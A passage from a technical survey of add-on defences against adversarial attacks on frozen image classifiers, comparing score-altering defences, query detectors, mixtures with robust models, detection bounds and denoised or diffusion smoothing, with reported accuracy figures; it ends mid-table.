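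Attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with 1,000 queries allowed per image, succeeded 40.5% of the time against AAA-sine, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 30.1% against the new defence. Each rate is the better result from two attacks, one using averaging and the other switching direction.

The last number is too low, because in another of their tests with the same model and the same budget of 0.05, ordinary Square succeeded against the new defence 33.8% of the time, more often than either adaptive attack. Averaging could hardly have helped, since the defence always gives the same answer for the same image. The test also allowed only 1,000 queries, far fewer than the one in which switching direction broke AAA-sine on 81.4% of images.

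### The decision boundary stays where it was

All of these defences aim to return the same top class as the base model. Apart from rare numerical errors, an image that fools the base model therefore also fools the defended one, so robust accuracy in the strict sense doesn't improve. White-box, transfer and label-only attacks work as well as before, although a white-box attacker has to ignore the add-on when computing gradients.

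Chen and colleagues say that AAA isn't meant for any of these. They add that it would raise the accuracy measured with AutoAttack, which they consider undesirable because the classifier's worst case doesn't improve. They consider score-based attacks the most practical threat, partly because transfer attacks need training data.

In their appendix, Chen and colleagues ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on the undefended CIFAR-10 model for 2,500 queries. RamBo was almost harmless when the change to an image was limited to a Euclidean length of 1.0, leaving accuracy at 94.7%, but at a limit of 2.5 accuracy fell to 10.4%. AAA leaves the labels alone, so RamBo should do just as well against the defended model. They report 63.5% accuracy for AAA at the 2.5 limit, but they measured it with the Square attack, and an attacker would pick RamBo instead.

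The service could instead return only the label. A score-based attacker would then have nothing to work with, and a label-only attacker would be no better off than under AAA. Altering the scores is therefore worthwhile only if honest users can still use them. AAA does fairly well here, since it improved calibration in the CIFAR-10 test. Random Logit Scaling raised the average calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%, depending on the range. Dashed Line Defense can turn a true margin of 5 into 0.3. With two classes, that would lower the top probability from 99% to 57%, and a company that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would send this one unnecessarily.

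### Watching for suspicious queries

Most of these attacks need many similar queries, so a service can also detect them by comparing each new query with earlier ones and flagging or rejecting those that look like steps in a search. This can catch even label-only attacks, which altered scores cannot stop.

Recent results are mixed. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, re-evaluated three detectors whose designers had reported a 0% success rate for a strong adaptive attack. The ordinary Square attack fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by one of them on 99.8% of images at a budget of 0.05. The most robust detector resisted attack until the researchers put the photograph inside a different border for each query and restarted the attack several times, which brought the success rate to 39%. That detector also raised many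 false alarms on images that look alike, such as speed-limit signs. Adding random cropping of the input lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 49% at a larger budget of 0.09.

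## Does it help if the head reads the input as well?

In principle, yes. In the two-feature example, the attacker can flip the base model's score but not the sign of the first feature, x1. Suppose the head receives x1 and adds a multiple of it to the score:

g(x) = f(x) + w · x1 = (1 + w) · x1 + 50 · x2

For a positive example, the attacker's best move is to lower x1 from 2 to 1.5 and x2 from 0.1 to −0.4. The defended score is then 1.5 · (1 + w) − 20, which is positive only if w is above about 12.3. Negative examples give the same numbers with the signs reversed.

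| w | clean score | worst score under attack | budgets it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no head) | 7 | −18.5 | below 0.14 |
| 5 | 17 | −11 | below 0.30 |
| 12 | 31 | −0.5 | below 0.49 |
| 13 | 33 | 1 | below 0.52 |

At the full budget of 0.5, a head with w = 12 does not help, because the attacker can still flip every example. A weaker head does help against smaller budgets.

### How strong the head has to be

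The same reasoning works for any number of classes. The margin of g is at least the margin of f plus the margin of h, where the margin of h is its correction to the correct class minus its largest correction to any other class. The defended classifier is therefore robust on an input if, for every allowed change δ,

margin of h at x + δ > −(margin of f at x + δ)

A simpler but stricter version requires the head's smallest margin over the whole budget to exceed the size of the base model's most negative margin. In the example, the two worst cases occur at the same point, so both versions require 1.5w to exceed 18.5.

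A head can meet this condition by multiplying all its scores by a large number, and raising w does this. At w = 13 the head supplies 26 of the 33 points in the clean score. As w grows further, the base model's influence shrinks until the head alone decides the class. This does no harm in the example, since x1 is always right. But a robust image classifier usually makes more mistakes on clean images than an ordinary one, so the designer of an image defense wants to keep some of the base model's influence.

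Logits make this hard because they have no upper limit, so an attacker may be able to push the base model's wrong logit far beyond any value the designer saw when choosing w.

### Mixing probabilities

Probabilities never leave the range from 0 to 1, so they limit how much damage the base model can do. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities of the base model and of a second classifier that someone has trained to be robust:

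p_mix = (1 − a) · p_base + a · p_robust

Let m be the robust model's probability margin, meaning its probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. For the worst case, assume that the attacker controls the base model completely and makes it give 100% to a wrong class k. The correct class y then leads k in the mixture by at least

−(1 − a) + a · m

which is positive when m > (1 − a)/a. If m stays above that threshold for every change within the budget, no attack within the budget can change the answer.

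With a = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose the attacked cat photograph makes the base model give 100% to "dog", while the robust model gives 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog". The mixture gives 48% to "cat" and 44% to "dog", so it classifies the photograph correctly. If the robust model gives 55% and 35%, the mixture gives 44% and 48%, and the attack succeeds. At a = 0.5, the robust model would have to give 100% to "cat", and below that value of a there is no guarantee.

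The threshold also limits how much the base model can help. If the robust model wrongly scores "dog" above "cat" by less than 0.25 on a clean photograph, and the base model gives "cat" a probability of 1, the mixture outputs "cat". Lowering a lets the base model correct more of the robust model's mistakes, but it also lets an attacker overturn more of the robust model's correct answers.

Bai and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved without assuming something about the base model. They also turn it into a certified guarantee for robust models whose probabilities provably change at a limited rate. If the probabilities of classes y and k change by at most L_y and L_k per unit of perturbation, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

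(m − (1 − a)/a) / (L_y + L_k)

where m is now the margin on the unperturbed input. (With several rival classes, the smallest such value counts.) For m = 0.85, mixing with a = 0.8 shortens the guaranteed distance by about 29%, compared with using the robust model alone.

The method grew out of *locally biased smoothing*, which is closer in form to a correction head. For two-class problems, locally biased smoothing adds a term to the base model's score, and a second classifier, originally a nearest-neighbour one, sets the term's sign. Nearest-neighbour classifiers reach only about 35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so Bai and colleagues used a robust neural network instead. They then compared mixing logits with mixing probabilities under several weightings, and a constant weight on probabilities gave the best balance. The mixture returns the logarithm of p_mix as its logits. Otherwise, an attack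 designed for logits would apply softmax twice, an error that Feng and colleagues also found in evaluations of Bayesian networks.

### Why the average beats either extreme

A mixture would be pointless if the robust model were equally sure of its right and wrong answers. Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes for a pair of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

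| classifier and test | accuracy (%) | average gap when right | average gap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard, clean images | 95.28 | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| standard, AutoAttack | 0.00 | – | 0.986 |
| robust, clean images | 83.53 | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| robust, AutoAttack | 40.75 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

On average, the robust model is more confident in its correct answers under attack (0.774) than in its mistakes on clean images (0.434), and the medians are further apart (0.933 and 0.378). A threshold of 0.378, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.73, would therefore let the base model correct up to half of the clean mistakes, while more than half of the correct answers under attack would be far above the threshold.

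Around a fixed weight of 0.5, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of what the robust model achieved alone. The attack followed the gradient of the whole mixture. Bai and colleagues also attacked each of the two networks separately and tested the mixture on the resulting images. At weights above 0.55, neither set of images lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did, as one would expect if the mixture's gradient was useful to the attacker. In the skeleton models with residual heads, by contrast, attacks that ignored the heads worked better.

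### Training a network to choose the weight

The best weight depends on the input. A clean image should go to the base model and an attacked one usually to the robust model. An image crafted against the robust model alone is an exception, because it rarely fools the base model. Adaptive smoothing, the full system of Bai and colleagues, therefore trains a third network, the mixing network, to output a weight a(x) for each image. Both classifiers stay frozen, and the mixing network takes features from two inner layers of each.

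The architecture comes from an earlier detector of adversarial examples, which is worrying. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten detection methods, and attacking the classifier together with this detector cut its detection rate to nearly zero. Bai and colleagues responded by training against harder attacks, which include a term that pushes a(x) down, towards the fragile base model.

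The training loss has two main parts. One penalises wrong answers from the mixture, and the other trains the mixing network on which classifier to prefer. The first isn't enough on its own because the robust model had memorised much of its training set. A ResNet-18 version got 93.01% of attacked training images right but only 45.55% of attacked test images. The training images would therefore give the mixing network few examples of the robust model being wrong.

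They then tested four attackers:

- PGD with the gradients of both classifiers but not of the mixing network.
- PGD with the gradient of the complete system.
- AutoAttack on the complete system.
- AutoAttack with an extra component that tries to lower a(x).

Like Li and colleagues' logit-correcting head, the mixing network overfitted to the attack it was trained on. On CIFAR-100, a version trained on the first attack kept 40.0% accuracy against that attack, but only 30.6% once PGD could use the mixing network's gradient and 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training on attacks from AutoAttack raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.9%, and the extra component lowered it only to 32.8%. This was about four points below the 37.0% of the robust model alone, but clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 80.9%.

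On CIFAR-10, the same procedure gave a poor trade-off, raising clean accuracy from 84.9% to 91.5% but lowering accuracy under the strongest attack from 53.1% to 42.7%. Bai and colleagues got a better trade-off by starting from stronger classifiers.

### Mixing without training

The mixing network gives an attacker another target, and its successor, *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), does without it. *MixedNUTS* mixes two frozen classifiers using only four parameters, which are found by a search on a small set of images.

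The base model contributes only its predicted class, with 100% confidence. This adds little harm under attack, because ordinary networks are already almost certain of their wrong answers. On clean images, where the base model is usually right, it gives the base model slightly more weight.

MixedNUTS transforms the robust model's logits to widen the difference between confident and hesitant answers. It rescales them to mean 0 and variance 1, adds a constant c, pushes small and negative values towards zero, raises the result to the power p and multiplies it by s. On CIFAR-100 the search gave c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and s = 0.612. With these values, if the two highest rescaled logits are 6 and 3, they become about 76 and 0.16, and the top class gets almost all the probability. If they are 3 and 2.5, they become 0.16 and 0.003, and the probabilities are nearly equal across the 100 classes.

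The fourth number is the weight a, which was 0.986 on CIFAR-100, 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.997 on ImageNet. By the threshold formula, the base model on CIFAR-100 can change the answer only when the robust model's transformed probabilities are within about 0.014 of each other. The base model therefore mostly breaks ties, but there are many near-ties after the transformation. In the search, about half of the robust model's mistakes on clean CIFAR-100 inputs fell below the threshold.

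Bai and colleagues choose s, p, c and a by first attacking the robust model once on 1,000 images and saving its logits. They then try 512 combinations of s, p and c. For each combination, they set the value of a so that 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers under attack stay above the threshold (99% on ImageNet). They keep the combination that leaves the fewest mistakes on clean images above the threshold. The attack takes one to three hours on one GPU, and the search takes under ten seconds on a laptop.

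In the table, each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. For the mixtures, these are adapted versions of AutoAttack.

| dataset | base model alone | robust model alone | adaptive smoothing | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.23 / 68.06 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 85.21 / 38.72 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
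| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0.00 | 78.92 / 59.56 | – | 81.48 / 58.50 |

Adaptive smoothing used a slightly different robust model on CIFAR-10, with 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS gains the most on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.87. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises by 1.92 points and robust accuracy falls by 1.36, so a defender who expects many attacks might prefer the robust model alone.

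### How the attacks were adapted to the mixture

A vote of 100% for the predicted class has no usable gradient, and the flattening step can also hide the gradient, so a standard white-box attack would make MixedNUTS look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues instead have the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack follow the gradient of a substitute that is easier to differentiate. The substitute uses the base model's ordinary probabilities and takes nine-tenths of the robust model's contribution from the untransformed logits. An image counts as an error only if it fools the real mixture.

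On CIFAR-100, this attack left 41.80% accuracy. When they let the gradient pass only through the transformation, accuracy was 42.97%, and the gradient-free Square attack then succeeded on 12 images where the gradient-based attacks had failed. With the better substitute, Square succeeded on no further images. They also tried using the real mixture in the forward pass and the substitute in the backward pass, which gave 41.91%, and they reported the lowest accuracy. This evaluation is much more convincing than the one for Wang and Diao's heads, where Square lowered accuracy far more than a gradient-based attack did.

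The result is still empirical. The mixing bound is exact, but for these large robust models the probability margin under attack is only an estimate from the strongest attack anyone has run.

### Where the robustness comes from

Every mixture in the table would score 0.00% under AutoAttack without the robust network. Removing the base model instead would lower clean accuracy by two to ten points and make the mixtures slightly more robust.

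The second network is also large. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS pairs a base model of 232 million weights with a robust model of 267 million. This can fairly be called an add-on because the base model is unchanged, but the "head" is a complete classifier that somebody had to train on attacked images, and the defender has to run both networks. A defender who can obtain such a network could use it instead of the base model. The reason to keep the base model is the extra clean accuracy.

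A second classifier doesn't seem to help when it is derived from the first model's output. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studies a hybrid in which an ordinary output layer labels a batch of images, and a second classifier compares each image's features with class prototypes built from those labels. When the prototypes came only from the ordinary layer's predictions, the hybrid had no real robustness. The apparent gain came from the way the prototypes depended on the predicted class. The repaired version trains the whole network, which a defender with a frozen model can't do.

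Several newer mixtures also stop freezing the base model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, use the same weighted sum with a ≥ 0.5, but each half is a mixture of experts, meaning several networks and a router that decides how much each one contributes. They report that training both halves together gives better accuracy and robustness than combining separately trained ones. Their measurements also suggest that a router can make an attack less effective without making the experts robust. On CIFAR-10, 50-step PGD against an undefended mixture of experts left 52.54% accuracy, while the same attack aimed only at the experts left 3.11%. The attack on the whole system was clearly failing, so the 69.09% that their defended version kept under PGD needs confirmation from stronger attacks. *Divided We Fall* (2025) also starts from pre-trained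 experts and then trains them jointly on attacked images.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps the guarantee but combines the models differently, with a router that sends each input to one expert. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, which makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The router has such a guarantee too, and the whole system's guarantee is the smaller of the router's and the expert's. A defender could include a frozen base model among the experts, but any input routed to it would get only the base model's own guarantee, which for an ordinary network is usually close to nothing. By contrast, in a mixture with a above 0.5, the robust model always influences the output.

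### AlignFix

*AlignFix* (Nirala, Tian and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that an image crafted to fool a robust model often fails to fool a standard one, and vice versa. It uses gradients from both models to change the input slightly towards the class that the standard model predicts. If the two models then agree, it accepts the prediction. Otherwise it returns the robust model's original answer.

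Suppose the robust model classifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog, while the standard model classifies it correctly. A small push towards "cat" may be enough to correct the robust model's answer. If an attack makes the standard model predict "dog" while the robust model still predicts "cat", the push is towards "dog". A sufficiently robust model won't change its answer, so the system returns "cat".

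Nirala and colleagues tested CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers and claim robustness against score-based, label-only and transfer attacks, but not white-box attacks. Excluding white-box attacks is sensible because an attacker who can fool the standard model chooses the direction of the defence's change, so the robust model has to withstand that change and the attacker's together.

AlignFix should be compared with the robust model alone, since adversarial training already stops most query attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the success rate of Square, the strongest black-box attack in its test, fell from 79.04% to 16.06% against a plain adversarially trained model. To justify the second model, AlignFix has to improve on such a baseline, or match it with better clean accuracy.

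### Is detecting an attack any easier?

All of these systems would be simpler if a small network could reliably detect attacked inputs, because the defender could then keep the base model for clean inputs and handle the rest differently. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that building such a detector would mean solving most of the original problem.

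Take a classifier that may also reject inputs. Call it robust on an image at budget ε if it gets the clean image right and, for every change within ε, either gives the right answer or rejects. Tramèr builds from it an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at ε/2. Given an input x̂, which may be an attacked version of x, the new classifier works like this:

1. It runs the detector on x̂ and returns the label if the detector accepts.
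2. If the detector rejects, it searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the clean image x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never accepts a wrong answer, so the label is right. The argument is the same as for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

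Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. This lowers clean accuracy, possibly to the level of the classifier's robust accuracy.

Bai and colleagues prove that some weighting a(x) would make their mixture right whenever either classifier is right, as long as images with different labels have separate neighbourhoods. Their proof sets a to 0 where the base model is right and to 1 everywhere else. A detector using that weighting would give the base model's answer where a = 0 and reject where a = 1. With the 98.5% accurate base model on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, this detector would imply a classifier with 98.5% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79%. The weighting exists mathematically, but a ResNet-18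 is unlikely to learn it from a set of attacked images.

Tramèr applied the same test to 14 published detectors. The results reported for twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector, for example, had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes of Euclidean length 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that length. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

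A claim that passes the test can still be false. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, because its reported results came to at least 66% at 8/255, below the 79% for classifiers at 4/255. Attacks that copied the logits of genuine images still defeated it.

The theorem's classifier has to search a whole neighbourhood for every rejected input, which is intractable for a deep network, so a fast and robust detector could exist even if no fast classifier matches it. Tramèr doubts that extra computation at prediction time would help much, because the known limits on robust classifiers seem to come from a shortage of data, but calls this an open question. Detection may also be easier than classification by a factor of two in the perturbation budget. The certified results fit that pattern, since the best provable classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255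 and a provable detector had 37% at 8/255.

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image, where size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed. It also concerns the worst change within the budget, so it doesn't rule out a detector with the weaker goal of stopping an attacker who has only a few hundred queries or who transfers images from another model.

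## What access to the base model does the defender need?

MixedNUTS takes nothing from the frozen base model except its predicted class. Yang and colleagues' FACM reads its inner layers and backpropagates through it as well. What a defender can build therefore depends first on what the model's owner hands over:

| the defender gets | this is enough for |
|---|---|
| the predicted class | MixedNUTS |
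| the top few scores | Dashed Line Defense, which needs only the two highest |
| all class probabilities | mixtures that average probabilities, and rules that compare classes with each other |
| all logits | Li and colleagues' network, and Wang and Diao's heads once somebody has trained them |
| gradients with respect to the input | AlignFix, and the training of Wang and Diao's heads |
| values in the inner layers | FACM, and the mixing network in adaptive smoothing |

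In practice each level includes the ones above it.

Most correction heads won't work with a service that returns only the five highest-scoring of 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues' network relied mostly on a few fixed classes such as "manhole cover", which will seldom be among the top five. PGD can also push the true class out of the top five, so that its score isn't returned.

A customer with access to the base model may still have no access to its training data. *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) takes a detector trained on unrelated data, adapts it to the unlabelled images that arrive at test time, and filters high-frequency detail out of suspicious ones, all without changing the base model. But the defence depends on the detector, and attackers who know about a detector have usually evaded it.

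### What probabilities leave out

Many services return probabilities and keep the logits to themselves. Taking logarithms recovers most of the information:

log p_k = z_k − log(e^z_1 + … + e^z_K)

The last term is the same for every class, so it does not change the differences between logits, including the margin. For the original cat photograph, the logits 4.1, 2.3 and −0.5 become −0.16, −1.96 and −4.76, and the margin is still 1.8. ALU, which picks the class whose logit rose the most after a clean-up, would pick the same class.

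Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. Logits of 14.1, 12.3 and 9.5 give exactly the same probabilities as the cat's logits. Only a head that receives raw logits, as Li and colleagues' network does, can use their average as a cue, for instance if an attack tends to raise all 1,000 together.

The lost information matters more for Wang and Diao's training objective, which uses the sum of e^z_k over all classes to measure how plausible an input is. If the z_k are log probabilities, that sum is always 1. The base model's output would then give every image the same plausibility, including random noise, and any difference would have to come from the head's output.

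Rounding the probabilities removes more information. If a service rounds to four decimals, any class whose logit is more than about ten below the top one gets a probability of zero. PGD tends to produce unusually confident logits, so this is most likely on attacked images, where the head needs the true class's score.

### The price of gradients from queries

Training the heads in Wang and Diao's defence requires gradients through the frozen model, 20 for each training example in the version for skeletons, although they call the defence black-box. A defender who has the model as a file can compute these gradients without looking at the architecture. A customer of a service that returns only scores has to estimate them.

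The standard estimate is the central difference. For each input value i, the defender nudges that value up and down by a small μ and compares the answers:

∂f_k/∂x_i ≈ [ f_k(x + μe_i) − f_k(x − μe_i) ] / 2μ

where e_i is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. Every query returns all ten logits, so the number of classes doesn't matter, but the number of input values does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, which makes 6,144 queries per gradient. With 20 steps on each of 50,000 training images, that comes to

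6,144 × 20 × 50,000 ≈ 6.1 billion queries

for one pass over the data. At 1,000 queries a second, this would take 71 days. If each of the five heads ran its own 20 steps, as in the skeleton version, the total would be about 31 billion. Nudging each value in one direction only would halve these figures, at some cost in precision. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a single gradient would take about 301,000 queries.

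A defender can avoid most of this. The gradient for the head's own weights doesn't pass through the base model, so the defender needs only the logits of attacked images. The defender could make those images by attacking a public substitute model or by using a score-based attack such as Square. At 100 queries per image, Square would need 5 million queries per pass, more than a thousand times fewer. The head would then learn to correct the particular attack used, which is why Li and colleagues' heads failed on attacks they hadn't trained on.

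### A guarantee that needs only labels

Add-ons can also go in front of the base model, which leaves it just as frozen. *Denoised Smoothing* puts a denoiser there, a network that removes random noise from images, and predicts by majority vote:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image.
2. Run the denoiser on the noisy image.
3. Ask the base model for a label.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and return the most frequent label.

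The noise around an image and the noise around a slightly altered copy overlap heavily, so a small alteration can shift the vote only by a limited amount. Suppose the winning label comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and a 90% to 10% vote, R is 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With 99% to 1%, it is 0.58. The proof makes no assumption about the base model or the attacker, so the result holds against white-box attacks too, and gradient masking can't inflate it.

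Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender must query the base model on many noisy copies of each input and use a statistical lower bound. *Denoised Smoothing* used 10,000 copies per image in most tests, but only 100 for the four commercial services. At σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.37, even if every copy gets the same label, compared with 0.80 for 10,000 copies.

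The denoiser can learn simply to restore clean images, without any access to the base model. It works better if its training also penalises changes in the base model's label, but this takes gradients through the base model. For a secret model, *Denoised Smoothing* used the gradients of other, public classifiers. The table gives the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, then the share of test images it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, in percent:

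| | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| no denoiser | 12 / 4 | 9 / 3 |
| denoiser trained with public classifiers | 56 / 31 | 68 / 20 |
| denoiser trained through the base model | 60 / 33 | 62 / 41 |
| classifier retrained on noisy images, no denoiser | 70 / 52 | 77 / 45 |

On ImageNet, gradient access added only two points of certified accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it doubled the figure.

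These numbers aren't comparable with robust accuracies at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only 2.3/255, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74. On ImageNet, an evenly spread perturbation with a norm of 0.5 changes each value by only 0.33/255.

### Training the denoiser with fewer queries

Zhang, Yao and colleagues train the denoiser on the secret model itself, using only queries. Doing this directly has the same problem as before, because the denoiser's output has 3,072 values. They therefore put an autoencoder between the denoiser and the base model. The encoder compresses the denoised image to 192 numbers, and the decoder turns those back into an image for the base model.

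The defender owns the denoiser and the encoder and can backpropagate through them exactly. Only the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's 192 outputs has to be estimated from queries. The defender does this by nudging each output once, in one direction. This takes 193 queries, including one for the starting point, which is about 32 times fewer than central differences on the pixels. The decoder stays fixed during this stage and is effectively part of the black box.

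They compared this with a cheaper estimate that nudges all the numbers at once in random directions and averages the results. Its variance grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of queries. These are their results for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| how the denoiser gets its gradients | clean accuracy | certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| exact, no autoencoder | 71.80 | 30.22 |
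| 192 random directions, no autoencoder | 44.81 | 5.06 |
| 192 random directions, autoencoder | 63.13 | 27.84 |
| each of the 192 numbers in turn, autoencoder | 72.23 | 35.50 |
| exact, autoencoder | 75.97 | 38.50 |

The query-trained version, which uses an autoencoder, beats training with exact gradients and no autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra smoothing from the autoencoder. However, the exact-gradient baseline looks weak, since *Denoised Smoothing* reached 41% with exact gradients on the same architecture at the same radius. For a defender who can only send queries, the query-trained version's 35.5% is still a clear gain over the 20% that *Denoised Smoothing* reached with public classifiers.

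The method is much less practical for a customer who pays for queries. Training makes 600 passes over the data with 192 queries per image in each pass, or about 5.8 billion queries. That is roughly as many as a single pass of Wang and Diao's loop needs with central differences. Zhang and colleagues could run this many because their "black box" was on their own GPU. Each pass took 29 minutes, compared with one minute using exact gradients, so 600 passes take about 12 days.

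Training the defense without exact gradients is harder on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the autoencoder compressed each image from 150,528 values to 1,152. Clean accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 89.3% for exact gradients without the autoencoder, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43.1%, compared with 68.9%. Most of that loss comes from the compression, since exact gradients with the same autoencoder reached only 71.1% and 53.6%.

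### Diffusion models as denoisers

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a public diffusion image generator as the denoiser, so the defender doesn't have to train one. This works because diffusion generators learn to remove noise across a wide range of strengths. The defender picks the generator's step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy image to match that step, and runs the generator once.

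On ImageNet, with a public 305-million-parameter classifier that scores 88.6% by itself, the smoothed system had 82.8% clean accuracy and 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The best earlier certified accuracy at that radius was 57%, even counting methods that train the classifier for the purpose. The advantage shrinks as the radius grows, and by radius 3 the system is behind, with 13.1% certified accuracy compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained system. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at high noise levels the generator starts to invent content and draws features of another class.

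A single generator step gave more faithful images than the usual many small steps, because each small step adds fresh noise and destroys information about the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also warns that a multi-step process is slow and accumulates errors, until the result differs substantially from the clean image. The warning doesn't apply to every multi-step method. Using a sampler that adds no noise along the way and runs the generator 35 times per image, Carlini and colleagues raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on heavily noised images (σ = 1) from 35.8% to 53.8%.

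Each vote takes one pass through the generator and one through the base model. A prediction can use as few as ten votes, but a certificate took 10,000 on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues measured 825 images per second on CIFAR-10, so certifying one image there takes about two minutes. A customer who pays per query would pay for every vote.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36% to 53% by adding a second round of smoothing after the diffusion model. They designed it for classifiers already trained for smoothing, so a defender with an ordinary frozen model shouldn't expect the same gain. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests diffusion denoising in front of an off-the-shelf vision model that feeds several tasks, under varying noise levels and attacks. This is closer to the situation of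 a company that can't retrain a shared model.

### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, also change the input, but without noise or training. An attacker moves the image so that the model becomes less confident in the right class. Their layer moves it so that the model becomes more confident in whatever class it currently predicts. It first asks the base model for its label ŷ, and then takes two steps

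γ ← γ − 0.15 · sign( ∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ) )

and returns the base model's scores for x + γ. The two steps can change a pixel value by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual budget of 8/255. The layer needs the gradient with respect to the input for every prediction, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only scores.

Alfarra and colleagues reported that the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, while clean accuracy stayed at 88.25%. On an ordinary classifier, they reported a rise from 4.8% to 72.7% under NES, a score-based attack, with 10,000 queries. They also proved, under some assumptions, that a simple query attack needs more queries when the layer is present.

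But like AAA, the layer almost never changes the predicted class, so an image that fools the base model also fools the defended one. Alfarra and colleagues point this out, and call an attacker who exploits it the least realistic case. Based on their measurement of the base model, the defended one can have at most about 60.5% robust accuracy, which eliminates the entire gain.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) that even this attacker isn't necessary. They ran RayS, a label-only attack, with 10,000 queries and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. Images crafted on the bare classifier lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases. They argue that the layer makes the model highly confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and misleads any attack that relies on scores or gradients. The layer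 also made predictions take eight times as long.

The layer was one of nine defences in the study by Croce and colleagues that run an optimisation for each input. The original evaluations overstated the robustness of all nine, and four of the defences weakened a base model that was already robust. Some of the errors came from how the designers transferred attacks from the base model to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the "attacked" images from a robust base model were clean. One defence scored 60.9% on such images, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest perturbations they had found, whether or not these had fooled the base model. Anyone who tests a correction head with images crafted on the base model can make the same mistake.

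Only one of the nine defenses made an ordinary classifier much more robust. It adds noise to the image, removes the noise with a generative model in ten steps, and averages the predictions over ten repeats. Its designers reported 69.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and colleagues measured 33.7%, compared with 0% for the base model alone. Each prediction took 176 times as long as one from the base model.

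## What is lost by leaving the base model unchanged?

The main loss is robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack, scores 75.28% at a budget of 8/255. The residual heads of Wang and Diao scored at most 15.5%. A defender who could retrain the model but attaches such a head instead loses about 60 percentage points.

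### The best adversarially trained networks

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 models from RobustBench. The newest dates from 2024, and the best ImageNet result comes from a network that isn't in the survey. These are the leading results, in percent:

| test | network | clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
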